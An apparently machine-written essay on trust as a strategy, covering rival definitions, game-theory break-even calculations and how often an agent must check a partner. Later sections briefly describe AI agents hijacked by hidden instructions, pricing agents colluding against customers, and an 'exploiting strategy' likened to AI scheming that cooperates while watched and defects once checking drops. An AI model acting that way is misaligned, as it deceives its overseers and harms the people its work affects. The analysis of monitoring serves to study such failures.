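# Trust as a strategy among agents: motives, shared beliefs and when cooperation pays

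## What trust between agents means

Trust is a relation between agents in which one makes itself vulnerable to another in the hope of gaining from cooperation. For example, a shopkeeper hands stock to a travelling seller before being paid, or a program passes part of its work to a second program and builds on the result. In both cases, one party acts first and the other can then fail to do its part. Economists, philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists all study such situations. They agree fairly well on when the risk is present, but much less on which part of the situation the word "trust" refers to.

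An agent is anything that chooses between actions based on its goals and beliefs, such as a person, a firm or a piece of software. Its objective function scores outcomes by how good they are for it; economists usually call this a "utility function" and AI engineers a "reward function". Its beliefs are what it takes to be true or probable, including about other agents. The trustor is the agent that makes itself vulnerable, and the trustee is the agent whose conduct the outcome then depends on. The sociologist Barbalet stresses in *Trust and its Consequences* that the trustor accepts dependence on someone else before learning whether that person will exploit it. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, add that a trustor must have goals, because an agent without goals has nothing to lose. They do not require the trustee to have goals, or even a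 mind.

### Four games

Game theory reduces the situation to choices and payoffs. Suppose two agents each choose either to cooperate or to defect, without seeing the other's choice. An agent's payoff is T (temptation) if it defects while the other cooperates, R (reward) if both cooperate, P (punishment) if both defect, and S (the sucker's payoff) if it cooperates while the other defects. These payoffs are scores from the agent's own objective function, so they include everything it cares about, not only money. The order of the four payoffs determines which game the agents are playing.

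| Game | T | R | P | S | Order | An agent's best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | T > R > P > S | Defect, whatever the other does |
| Stag hunt | 8 | 9 | 7 | 0 | R > T > P > S | Do what the other does |
| Snowdrift game | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | T > R > S > P | Do the opposite of what the other does |

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent whose partner cooperates gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the agent gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better either way, so two agents who reason like this get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

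In the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag together or go after hares separately. Neither gains by betraying a partner who cooperates, since sharing the stag yields a payoff of 9 and leaving for hares yields 8. But each may still choose hares if he doubts that the other will turn up, because a hunter who waits alone for the stag gets nothing.

In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a drift that either of them could clear. Each does better to let the other shovel alone (5) than to help (3). But if one refuses to shovel, the other does better to clear the drift alone and get home (1) than to stay stuck (0). The payoffs are the same as in the prisoner's dilemma, except that the values of P (neither cooperates) and S (cooperating alone) are swapped.

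The trust game differs from all of these because the agents move in turn. The trustor can keep what she has, in which case both agents get 1, or hand it over and let the trustee decide. If he shares the gain, both get 3; if he keeps it, he gets 5 and she gets 0. Laboratory versions usually let the trustor send any part of a sum, which the experimenter then multiplies, but the all-or-nothing version makes the arithmetic easier. Let p be the trustor's probability that the trustee will share. Handing over has the higher expected payoff when pR + (1 − p)S > P, which means p > (P − S)/(R − S). Here R = 3, S = 0 and P = 1, so the threshold is one third.

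### Rival definitions

According to the psychologist Morton Deutsch's 1958 definition, as quoted by Castelfranchi and Falcone, a person trusts that an event will happen if he expects it and acts on that expectation even though he would lose more by being wrong than he would gain by being right. This definition excludes the trustor in the trust game, who risks losing 1 (going from 1 to 0) to gain 2 (going from 1 to 3). It covers only cases where the event must be more than 50% likely for the risk to be worth taking. Castelfranchi and Falcone call this restriction arbitrary. In their view, the more an agent has to lose, the more trust it needs, and this need rises smoothly from small everyday risks to large ones.

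The sociologist Diego Gambetta defined trusting someone as thinking it probable enough that he will do something that helps us, or at least does not harm us, for us to consider cooperating with him (quoted in Cohen 2023, *Trust as an intrinsic good, moral reason to trust*). His definition has no clause about stakes. It fits the trust game exactly, where "enough" means more than one third. Economists took up the same idea. Furlong, in *The Conceptualization of 'Trust' in Economic Thought*, describes their version as purely calculative, with agents that form subjective probabilities about how others will act and try to limit the cost of gathering information.

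The economist Oliver Williamson argued that if trust is only a probability, the word adds nothing to "risk" and economists should drop it. Castelfranchi and Falcone agree that this would follow, but they deny that trust is only a probability. Their example is a worried father whose daughter is out with a young man he does not know. The father asks his son, who goes to the same school, about the young man's character and upbringing. He does not ask for the probability that something bad will happen, or about the colour of the young man's car. A theory that starts from the probability alone cannot explain why the young man's character matters and his car does not.

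Castelfranchi and Falcone also discuss a narrower definition from game theory, under which there is trust only if the trustor's act gives the trustee a selfish reason to let her down. The trust game meets this definition because the trustee gets 5 if he keeps everything and only 3 if he shares. The stag hunt does not meet it, even though a hunter who waits for a partner can lose everything. Castelfranchi and Falcone find the definition too pessimistic because an act of trust can just as well give the trustee a reason to deliver, such as a chance to show what he can do, and because partners in any joint plan rely on each other without a conflict of interest.

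The political scientist Russell Hardin asked why a trustee would deliver. His answer was *encapsulated interest*. In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), as quoted by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, he explains that I trust you because I think you value the continuation of our relationship and "therefore have your own interests in taking my interests into account". The trustee need not care about the trustor's welfare for its own sake. It is enough that a seller, for example, wants next month's stock and so has a reason to return this month's money.

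Castelfranchi and Falcone's own proposal treats trust as a structure of beliefs and goals. The shopkeeper wants her money. She believes that she needs the seller, or at least does better with him than without him. She also believes that he can sell, that he intends to, that he will not change his mind halfway, and that he himself thinks he can do it. The degree of trust then comes out as a product:

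degree of trust = opportunity × ability × intention × persistence

Each factor measures, from 0 to 1, how sure the trustor is on that point, and the factors are assumed to be independent. The result is a probability that can be traced back to the trustor's reasons.

Trust can also be defined by the trustor's conduct, so that an agent trusts another to the extent that it goes ahead without checking. Cohen quotes a 1995 definition by the management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, who call trust a willingness to be vulnerable to another party whether or not one can monitor or control that party. In the stronger view given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who monitor and constrain others may rely on them but do not trust them. Cohen gives the standard business example of a firm that saves time and money by ordering from a long-standing supplier without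 a contract or monitoring.

### Three sellers

Three versions of the travelling seller show how these definitions differ. The watched seller would pocket the money if he could, but the shopkeeper's clerk rides with him and counts every sale. The hostile expert sells better than anyone in the district, but works for a rival shop and would like to see this one fail. The loyal bungler wants the shop to prosper and hopes to work for it for years, but loses money on every trip. In each case, the shopkeeper knows all of this.

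| Definition | Watched seller | Hostile expert | Loyal bungler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation (Deutsch) | Trust, if she has more to lose than to gain | No trust | No trust |
| Subjective probability (Gambetta) | Trust | No trust | No trust |
| Encapsulated interest (Hardin) | No trust, since his motive is the clerk | No trust | Sound motive, competence left open |
| Beliefs and goals (Castelfranchi and Falcone) | Trust in the arrangement, little in the man | Ability without willingness | Willingness without ability |
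| Reduced checking | No trust | No trust | No trust |

The watched seller is a hard case for anyone who equates trust with expectation. He will almost certainly bring the money back, but if the shopkeeper trusted him, she probably wouldn't pay the clerk. In a starker example from Hardin, reported in Henry Farrell's chapter *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, I hold a gun to your head. I know very well what you will do, but trust is not involved. You have an overwhelming interest in obeying me, but not because you want to keep dealing with me.

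Castelfranchi and Falcone would treat the watched seller differently, because they reject the idea that surveillance and contracts replace trust where it is missing. On their view, the shopkeeper has *internal* trust in the seller's abilities and will, and *external* trust in the circumstances around him, and the more she has of one, the less she needs of the other. This is a reasonable description of how people do business, but it stretches the word "trust" to cover arrangements that people set up when they distrust each other.

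Neither the probability of success nor the amount of checking is enough on its own to distinguish the hostile expert from the loyal bungler, though the shopkeeper ought to treat them quite differently. Defining trust as reduced checking has a further weakness, because an agent may skip checks that are impossible or too expensive, or skip them out of carelessness, and an observer would see the same conduct each time. Hardin's formula distinguishes the two men by motive, but the shopkeeper must also judge their competence separately before she can decide anything.

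These accounts are more compatible on questions of strategy than their proponents' disputes suggest. Whether the shopkeeper should hand over the stock depends on the probability. If it is too low, what she can do about it depends on the beliefs behind it. How much she then checks is a separate choice with its own drawbacks.

### Cooperation, reliance and trustworthiness

The watched seller cooperates whether or not anyone trusts him. Whole communities can work this way. Hardin (2004) notes that in a very small, close society free-riders face sanctions, so self-interest and moral commitment both lead people to cooperate, and either might have been enough. A society too large for its members to know one another needs some regulation to get the same result.

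An agent can also trust its partner without cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent certain that its partner will cooperate still gets 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating, so its confidence gives it no reason to cooperate and makes defection more profitable. In the stag hunt, the same confidence makes cooperation the best reply. An agent may also think well of a partner but hold back because the stakes are too high. Steve Marsh, a computer scientist who wanted to represent trust in a form that computers could use, includes this in his model in *And so, to Calculations*, where an agent decides by comparing how much trust it has in a situation with how much it needs there.

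People can rely on someone without trusting them. In a story that philosophers often repeat, Immanuel Kant's neighbours set their clocks by his daily walk. If he had skipped it one day, they would have had the wrong time, but he would not have betrayed them. According to the philosopher Annette Baier, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, trust differs from mere reliance because it can be betrayed and not just disappointed.

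Cohen says the difference lies in commitments. The trustor relies on something the trustee has undertaken to do, either by promising or by taking on a role such as doctor. Cohen objects that definitions based on expectation give the trustee no part, since the trustor can assess him, predict what he will do and act on the prediction without his ever knowing. Cohen's account explains well why Kant owed his neighbours nothing, but it fits the games less well. Two hunters who have never spoken have made no commitments, yet each is still exposed to what the other decides. An account of trust as a strategy has to cover them too, so it needs the wider notion, in which commitments are one of the things that can make a trustee's conduct more predictable.

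Trustworthiness is a property of the trustee, while trust is a property of the trustor. In the trust game, trustworthiness is whatever leads the trustee to share when he could have kept 5. The trustor can trust too much or too little. Castelfranchi and Falcone describe two kinds of over-confidence: she may rate someone more highly than he deserves, or she may rate him correctly but risk too much on a poor chance of success. If she has too little confidence, she loses good partners, spends time on controls, and writes instructions so detailed that the trustee can no longer use his own judgement. Castelfranchi and Falcone suggest that she should stop looking for evidence about him when the next piece would take more effort than it is worth to her decision.

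### Competence and motives

Nearly every account of trust separates whether the trustee can do something from whether he will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that to trust people, we must be able to rely on them to be competent and willing. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman divide the grounds of trust into ability, benevolence and integrity, and the last two concern motive. A psychology textbook from FORRT defines trust as vulnerability together with the belief that the other party is able and willing to act for our benefit, and will do so.

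The product formula shows why ability and intention should be kept separate. Suppose the shopkeeper puts one seller's ability at 0.5 and his intention at 1, and another's ability at 1 and his intention at 0.5. If nothing else is in doubt, her degree of trust in each is 0.5, well above the one third that the trust game requires. But she would have to raise it in different ways. Training will help the first seller, but sending the clerk to count his sales will not. For the second, she can send the clerk, or offer a share of the profits or the prospect of more work.

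The formula gives the hostile expert and the loyal bungler the same score of zero, because the expert's intention is zero and the bungler's ability is zero. But the expert can do far more damage, since his skill serves goals that conflict with the shopkeeper's. The formula measures only the chance of success, so it does not account for the danger that skill adds in a hostile partner. Castelfranchi and Falcone partly address this with a separate limit on acceptable damage, which can stop a trustor however good the odds are. Their assumption that the factors are independent is also doubtful, given their own view that it is difficult to trust someone who does not trust himself. A trustee who doubts his own ability may well give up sooner.

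### Two settings in which AI agents meet

These distinctions now matter in practice for LLM agents, which are large language models that take actions through tools or messages. The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, a research agenda with more than a hundred contributors from 13 countries, distinguishes two settings in which these agents interact.

In one of them, the agents form a team that serves a single user or overall goal, as when a coding assistant hands parts of a job to sub-agents. The Consensus calls for safe delegation, reliable communication between the agents, and protection against cascading failures and weakest links. These are largely questions of competence, since the agents are all supposed to work toward the same result. Motives still matter, because an attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in the material it reads, leaving the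 team with a skilled but hostile member. The companion report to the Consensus describes precautions that work whatever the cause of the failure, such as limiting how far agents may pass a task on and giving each sub-agent a separate context.

In the other setting, the agents represent different users, whose interests may conflict. The Consensus gives financial trading agents as one example. Such agents need to be able to reach safe cooperative outcomes and withstand uncooperative or hostile partners. The Consensus states that developers do not currently train LLM agents to deal strategically with competing or adversarial agents. Research on multi-agent systems and on multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error while interacting with each other, has produced methods for reaching cooperative outcomes more reliably, but nobody has yet applied them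 to the most advanced models.

The Consensus lists miscoordination, conflict and undesirable collusion as the risks for AI agents with different principals. Collusion differs from the other two because the agents cooperate too well. Two pricing agents that can count on each other to keep prices high may work well together, but their customers pay more as a result.

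## When cooperating pays more than competing

An agent deciding whether to cooperate has to weigh what it gains if its partner cooperates against what it loses if its partner does not. In many games the two balance at some probability that the partner will cooperate, called the agent's break-even belief. An agent that thinks its partner is more likely than that to cooperate does better on average by cooperating. In other games no such probability exists, and the agent cannot do better by cooperating unless its motives or the length of the relationship change.

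### Trusting a stranger once

*Heuristic Trust* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2025) describes a trust game with money. The trustor and the trustee each start with 100. If the trustor keeps her 100, the game ends. If she hands it over, the experimenter quadruples it, so the trustee holds 500. He can then split the money evenly, leaving each with 250, or keep it all, leaving her with nothing.

Let p be the probability that he splits the money. She earns 250p on average if she hands it over and 100 for certain if she keeps it, so handing it over pays more on average when p > 0.4. The same reasoning gave a threshold of one third in the earlier trust game.

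Comparing her loss with her gain gives the same number. She loses 100 if he betrays her and gains 150 if he does not, so her break-even belief is 100/(100 + 150) = 0.4. Every break-even belief below is likewise the loss from cooperating with the wrong partner divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from cooperating with the right one.

The trustor may risk more than money. Krueger and colleagues note that betrayal hurts more when the trustee has promised to reciprocate. If the hurt is as bad for her as losing another 50, her worst outcome falls from 0 to −50, and her break-even belief rises to 150/300, or 0.5. The trustee's payoff is not part of this calculation, but it is evidence about p, since he gives up 250 by splitting. According to Krueger and colleagues, trustors tend to neglect this evidence and look mainly at their own payoffs.

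Their main objection to this kind of calculation is that the trustor does not know p. In a single game between strangers who cannot talk, she has almost nothing from which to estimate it. They recommend rules of thumb instead, such as asking what she would do in the trustee's place and assuming that he is probably similar. This is a fair point, but she only has to judge whether p is above or below 0.4, not whether it is 0.7 or 0.9. The objection is much stronger when her best guess is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.6.

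The value of p can also depend on how much the trustor sends. Krueger and colleagues cite evidence that, in versions where she may send part of her money, trustees return more than she put in only if she sends everything. Sending less to limit her risk may therefore reduce her chance of a gain.

### When both agents choose at once

In the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, let p be the probability that the other agent cooperates. The two options are then worth, on average:

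cooperating: pR + (1 − p)S

defecting: pT + (1 − p)P

Cooperating is better when p(R − T) > (1 − p)(P − S). The left side is what the agent gains by cooperating with a cooperator, and the right side is what it loses by cooperating with a defector, each weighted by its probability. If R is greater than T, the condition becomes:

p > (P − S)/((R − T) + (P − S))

In the stag hunt with R = 9, T = 8, P = 7 and S = 0, a hunter who goes after the stag instead of hares gains 1 if his partner does the same and loses 7 if his partner doesn't. The stag is therefore the better choice only if he thinks the chance that his partner will join him is above 7/(1 + 7), or 7/8. If he is 80% sure, he should still go after hares, which would earn him 7.8 on average, compared with 7.2 for the stag.

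Reducing the possible loss greatly lowers the break-even belief, even if the hunters' opinions of each other's character stay the same. If a hunter who waited alone could still get 6, say because the other hunter owed him compensation, the break-even belief would fall from 7/8 to 1/2.

Laboratory subjects have similar difficulties in games of this kind. The survey *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) cites several experiments in which players failed to settle on the outcome that was best for all of them.

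### Why belief is not enough in a single prisoner's dilemma

With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the average advantage of cooperating over defecting is:

p(3 − 5) + (1 − p)(0 − 1) = −(1 + p)

This is negative for every p from 0 to 1, so an agent does better by defecting whatever it believes about its partner. The loss from cooperating grows as the agent becomes more confident that its partner will cooperate, from 1 when the partner is certain to defect to 2 when it is certain to cooperate.

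According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), an agent needs to know only its own payoffs to conclude that it should defect. It doesn't need to know what the other agent wants, or even whether the other agent is rational. Better information about the partner therefore can't make cooperation the better choice in a single round.

The encyclopedia also gives the everyday example of Bill, who has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, and Rose, who has a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Each must decide whether to give their cap to the other. Whatever Rose does, Bill ends up with one more cap by keeping his. The same is true for Rose, so they fail to make an exchange that both want. Markets have to overcome or avoid this problem.

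Suppose the agents may also refuse to play and take a payoff of 2. If an agent believes the other will cooperate with probability p, playing and defecting is worth 1 + 4p, which is more than 2 when p is above 1/4. Playing and cooperating is worth 3p, which is always less than 1 + 4p. So whether an agent should play now depends on its belief about the other, but whether it should cooperate still does not. People do not follow this logic strictly. In experiments by the political scientist John Orbell and the psychologist Robyn Dawes, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, people who could stay out earned more on average than people who had to play. Those who meant to cooperate expected others to be like themselves, so they chose to play more often and met one another.

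### When the agents will meet again

Repetition can make defecting less attractive because an agent that defects today may get a lower payoff later. Suppose that after every round, the same two agents play again with probability δ. They then play 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, which is ten rounds when δ is 0.9. Suppose also that the partner plays *grim trigger*, a very strict form of conditional cooperation in which it cooperates until the other agent defects once and then defects for good.

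An agent that always cooperates with this partner gets R in every round:

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)

An agent that defects at once gets T in the first round and P in every later one:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both totals by (1 − δ) shows that cooperating is at least as good when R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP. Solving for δ gives:

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With the standard payoffs, this threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. At exactly 0.5, always cooperating and always defecting are both worth 6. The agent cannot do better by cooperating for a while and defecting later, because it faces the same choice and the same expected future in every round it reaches. The partner's threat to keep defecting is also credible, because once both agents expect only defection, neither gains by cooperating alone.

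When its partner is more forgiving, an agent has reason to keep cooperating only if it expects a longer interaction. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other agent's previous move. An agent can defect once and get 5, cooperate in the next round and get 0 while tit-for-tat retaliates, and then return to mutual cooperation. Over those two rounds it expects 5, compared with 3 + 3δ from cooperating in both. Steady cooperation is therefore at least as good only if δ is 2/3 or more.

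The mathematician John Nash worked out much of this by the early 1950s. In comments on a draft report about the game, he described grim trigger and observed that when the number of rounds is indefinite, it is an equilibrium, meaning that neither agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. He also pointed out that a fixed chance of the game ending has the same effect as an interest rate on future payoffs. An impatient agent therefore behaves like one that expects the relationship to end soon, and a δ of 0.9 for patient agents may be much lower for one that urgently needs the money.

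### When the partner may be a permanent defector

The condition on δ assumes that the partner is a conditional cooperator, so it does not contain S, the payoff for cooperating alone. An agent meeting someone new cannot assume this. Suppose a share q of possible partners play grim trigger and the rest always defect. The agent can either play grim trigger itself, which means opening with cooperation, or always defect. The table gives its expected total payoff in each case.

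| Continuation probability δ | Grim trigger against grim trigger | Always defecting against grim trigger | Always defecting against a permanent defector | Grim trigger against a permanent defector | Break-even share q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5 | 5.7 | 1.7 | 0.7 | None |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1/2 |
| 0.75 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1/5 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 | 10 | 9 | 1/17 |

At δ = 0.6, an agent that opens with cooperation gains 1 if the partner is a conditional cooperator (7.5 instead of 6.5) and loses 1 if the partner is a permanent defector (1.5 instead of 2.5). It should open with cooperation if more than half of its possible partners are conditional cooperators. At δ = 0.9, the gain rises to 16 and the loss remains 1, so the share of conditional cooperators only needs to exceed 1/17, or about 6%.

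The loss stays at 1 because the agent finds out after one round what kind of partner it has and then stops cooperating. A longer future does not raise the price of this test, but the agent collects the benefit of a good partner in every later round. This is why a longer future makes trust cheaper. In general, opening with cooperation pays when:

q > (P − S)/((P − S) + δ(R − P)/(1 − δ) − (T − R))

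When δ is above 0.5, the four totals in each row have the same order as the payoffs of a stag hunt. In the repeated game, each agent therefore wants to do what the other does, so its choice again depends on what it believes the other will do. A shopkeeper who expects to deal with a seller for years can reasonably give him a small first consignment even if she thinks he is probably dishonest, provided she can stop after one loss.

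The table assumes that each agent can see what the other did without giving up any payoff, and it includes only two of infinitely many strategies. Including so few distorts the picture less than it might seem. When Dal Bó and Fréchette compared estimates of the strategies people used in 17 experimental treatments, permanent defection, grim trigger and tit-for-tat together made up the majority in 15 of them.

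### The folk theorem and what it leaves open

The calculations for grim trigger are a special case of a general result, the *folk theorem*. In any game, each agent has a minimum payoff, the lowest that the others can force on it when it responds as well as it can. In the standard prisoner's dilemma this minimum is 1, since an agent that always defects never gets less. By the folk theorem, if the agents are patient enough, any feasible combination of average payoffs that gives every agent more than its minimum can arise in an equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game.

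Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a demanding version of the folk theorem, in which agents value later payoffs less than earlier ones and must have a reason to carry out their threats. In their two-player proof, if either agent deviates, both hold down each other's payoffs for a set number of rounds and then return to the original arrangement. If either refuses to take part in the punishment, it starts again. With more than two players, the theorem needs an extra condition to ensure that the others can reward an agent for punishing. An earlier, simpler result by James Friedman covers any outcome that everyone prefers to an equilibrium of the single game. The punishment is to play that equilibrium for ever, as in grim trigger.

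The theorem shows that self-interested agents can sustain cooperation without a contract or any affection for each other. But it also covers many other outcomes. For example, one agent could cooperate in every round while the other defects in every third round. They would average 2 and about 3.7. Both averages are above 1, so sufficiently patient agents could sustain this unequal bargain too. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, however patient the agents are. Dal Bó and Fréchette's *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* quotes a later remark by Fudenberg and Maskin themselves, who called the theory of repeated games "somewhat disappointing" because it "does not make sharp predictions".

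People cooperate more when cooperation can be an equilibrium, but many still defect, contrary to economists' frequent assumption that agents will cooperate whenever an equilibrium allows it. For their survey, Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 subjects and more than 157,000 choices. The subjects played a series of repeated games, usually with a new partner each time, and a random draw decided when each game ended. By their fifteenth game, 53% cooperated in the first round where δ allowed cooperation in equilibrium, against 17% where it did not.

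The break-even share q explains some of the remaining variation. Where cooperation could be an equilibrium but q was above one half, people cooperated about as rarely as in single games. Cooperation was common only where q was very low. In one treatment, with δ = 0.875, q was 1/21 and most people cooperated. In another, very few cooperated even though δ was 0.75, well above the 0.5 needed for cooperation to be an equilibrium. The loss from cooperating alone was so large (equivalent to an S of −15 in the standard game) that a player had to be 80% sure that the partner would cooperate. Only 20 people took part in the second treatment, but the whole data set shows the same pattern.

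The effect of δ grows with experience. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated that, in a game with fairly mild temptation, raising δ from about 0.1 to about 0.9 increased first-round cooperation from 49% to 62% in people's first game, and from 20% to 81% by their fifteenth. People whose previous partner had opened with cooperation were 12 percentage points more likely to do so themselves, as one would expect if they were revising their estimate of q. A population that starts near the break-even share can therefore end up cooperating or defecting because of a few early encounters.

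### When everyone knows which round is last

All of this assumes that the agents never know when they have reached the last round. Suppose the travelling seller announces that he will retire after his tenth trip. On that trip he has no future business to protect, so he would keep the money, and the shopkeeper, expecting this, gives him no stock. But then nothing he does on the ninth trip can affect the tenth, so he has no reason to be honest then either. The same reasoning applies to the eighth trip and so on back to the first. Game theorists call this *backward induction*. Fudenberg and Maskin state that in the prisoner's dilemma with a fixed and commonly known number of rounds, defection in every round is the only equilibrium.

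The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* links this to a paradox that the economist Reinhard Selten described in 1978. A chain store faces possible competitors in a series of towns and could fight the early ones to frighten off the rest. A fierce reputation is worthless in the last town, so the store will not fight there. It then has no reason to fight in the town before that, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so it never fights.

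The argument is valid, but the incentive at each step is small. Two agents who play grim trigger for ten rounds of the standard game get 30 each. If one of them defects only in the last round, it gets 32. If both plan to do that, they get 28 each, and an agent that instead starts defecting in the ninth round gets 30. Each move to defecting one round earlier earns an agent 2 more, but if both keep making such moves, they eventually get 10 each.

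An agent that does not expect its partner to go through all of these steps may do well to start by cooperating. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) adapt the break-even share to a known number of rounds. For ten rounds of the standard game it is 1/17, the same as for a δ of 0.9, because the four totals are identical. They note that the calculation compares grim trigger only with permanent defection, although an agent facing grim trigger would do better still by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth.

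People often cooperate in such games. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play a hundred rounds, and they did not settle into permanent defection. Nash thought this was because nobody can reason backwards through a hundred moves. Embrey and colleagues tested a related idea, that longer games produce more cooperation because they require more steps of reasoning. They compared a four-round game with an eight-round game whose payoffs were less favourable to cooperation, chosen so that both had the same break-even share. First-round cooperation was also about the same in both, mostly between 40% and 60%. This suggests that extra rounds in games of this length encourage cooperation by making it more valuable, but it does not rule out Nash's explanation for a hundred rounds.

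In the same experiment, cooperation unravelled slowly. In eight-round games with favourable payoffs, it lasted six rounds at first, and only four or five after people had played many such games. Yet first-round cooperation rose to nearly 90% and had not begun to fall by the thirtieth game. When Embrey and colleagues simulated much longer experience, cooperation continued to decline but could remain substantial for a long time. Nachbar's *Evolution in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* similarly found, in simulations of evolving populations, that partial cooperation can flourish for long periods before defectors eventually eliminate it.

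A known ending reduces cooperation. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó compared games of fixed length with games that ended at random but had the same expected length. People cooperated significantly more when the ending was random. Agents that want to cooperate therefore have a reason to leave the end date open, or to make sure something valuable continues after it, such as a seller's reputation with other shops.

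A known last round threatens cooperation only when the payoff for exploiting a cooperating partner (T) is greater than the payoff for mutual cooperation (R), because an agent with no future rounds to consider would then rather defect. In a repeated stag hunt, a hunter who expects his partner to turn up in the last round still does better by turning up himself, so the ending gives him no new reason to defect. Backward induction also fails if the agents have even a small doubt about whether their partner is the kind that always reciprocates.

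## Trust as a decision to check less

The calculations so far assume that an agent automatically learns what its partner did in every round, but finding out often takes work. If the travelling seller comes back with less money than usual, the shopkeeper cannot tell from the money whether trade was slow or he kept some for himself. She could write to his customers or send the clerk with him next time, and what she spends on this is her monitoring cost. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a buyer who suspects that goods ordered online are fake and a user who wonders whether an LLM agent really did a task as asked. Reviews from other customers help only if someone checks that they are genuine.

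An agent that checks its partner less often saves effort but gives the partner a chance to cheat unnoticed. Perret and colleagues count reduced checking as trust only when the agent checks less because its partner has built up a good record, so an agent that never checks anyone does not qualify. An observer can measure this kind of trust from an agent's actions alone, separately from cooperation, even in an LLM agent whose inner workings nobody can interpret.

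### The trusting strategy and the exploiting strategy

A player using tit-for-tat needs to know their partner's last move. If finding out takes effort, the player must make that effort in every round, even after the partner has behaved well for a hundred rounds.

The trusting strategy starts as tit-for-tat and keeps a running count of the partner's cooperative moves minus its defections. Once the count reaches a threshold, the strategy cooperates without looking in most rounds and checks the partner's move only at random, with a fixed probability. If a check reveals a defection, it goes back to tit-for-tat for the rest of the game.

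The exploiting strategy takes advantage of this by cooperating until it reaches the threshold and then defecting in every round. Perret and colleagues compare it to scheming by an AI system, which behaves as its developers want while they watch it closely and pursues other goals once they stop. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) introduced both strategies for the prisoner's dilemma. The 2025 paper extends them to the stag hunt and the snowdrift game and lets agents make mistakes.

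Both papers use a smaller payoff scale than the games above, with R = 1 and P = 0. In the 2020 prisoner's dilemma, T = 2 and S = −1, and the game lasts 50 rounds on average. Once the trusting strategy reaches its threshold of 3, it checks with probability 0.25. Each check reduces the checker's payoff by 0.25. The table gives total payoffs over 50 rounds under these rules.

| Partner | Tit-for-tat | Trusting strategy | Always cooperating |
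|---|---|---|---|
| Steady cooperator | 37.5 | 46.3 | 50 |
| Exploiting strategy | −10.5 | −12.5 | −44 |
| Permanent defector | −13.5 | −13.5 | −50 |

With a steady cooperator, tit-for-tat earns 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 a round. The trusting strategy also earns 0.75 in each of the first three rounds, but after that it checks only one time in four, so it earns an average of 1 − 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.94, a round. Over the whole game, it averages about 0.93 a round.

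An exploiter can defect unnoticed until the first check. If each round has a one in four chance of a check, it defects four times on average, including the time it is caught. Each defection earns it 2 points and loses the trusting agent 1. The trusting agent ends up only 2 points worse off than tit-for-tat, because it checks less often. Against a steady cooperator, it is nearly 9 points better off. So if every partner is either a steady cooperator or an exploiter, the trusting strategy does better than tit-for-tat when more than about 18% are steady cooperators. Permanent defectors don't affect this comparison, because they never reach the threshold for trust.

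Most of the losses in the table's last two rows come from checking rather than from being exploited. After the trusting strategy catches an exploiter, it keeps checking whether the exploiter is still defecting, which loses it 0.25 points a round for about 43 rounds. An agent that stopped checking and defected from then on would lose nearly 11 fewer points. Neither paper includes such a strategy, so their models probably make conditional cooperation appear to lose more points than it has to.

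### How rarely an agent can check

Suppose that the trusting agent never cooperates again after it catches a defection. Let m be its probability of checking in a given round and δ the probability that the game continues. A partner that defects once gains T − R. If the agent catches it, the partner loses R − P in every later round, and on average there are δ/(1 − δ) of those. Defecting does not pay if:

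m × (R − P) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ T − R

Solving for m gives the lowest checking rate that deters exploitation:

m ≥ ((1 − δ)/δ) × (T − R)/(R − P)

In the example, δ is 0.98, so the partner expects 49 more rounds. It gains 1 by defecting and risks losing 1 in each of those rounds, so the agent needs to check only about one round in 49, or 2% of the time. Perret and colleagues calculate payoffs for a game of exactly 50 rounds, which raises the minimum to about 3.4% because a partner that defects near the end has little left to lose. Either way, checking 25% of the time is far more than deterrence requires. Against an agent that checks that often, an exploiter earns about 10 points in the whole game, while two trusting agents earn 46 each.

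With the standard payoffs of T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the lowest safe rate of checking is (1 − δ)/δ. It is 11% when δ is 0.9 and one third when δ is 0.75. When δ is 0.5, the agent must check every time, which matches the earlier threshold for grim trigger. A longer relationship therefore also lets the agent check less often. In the stag hunt, a partner gains nothing from betrayal, so the agent does not need to check to deter it.

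The formula assumes that every round matters equally. If the seller would gain 25 by keeping one large consignment, the shopkeeper has to check it with a probability of at least 25/49, or about half. If the seller would gain more than 49, even a guaranteed check won't deter him. An exploiter more patient than the one in the model would wait for such a round.

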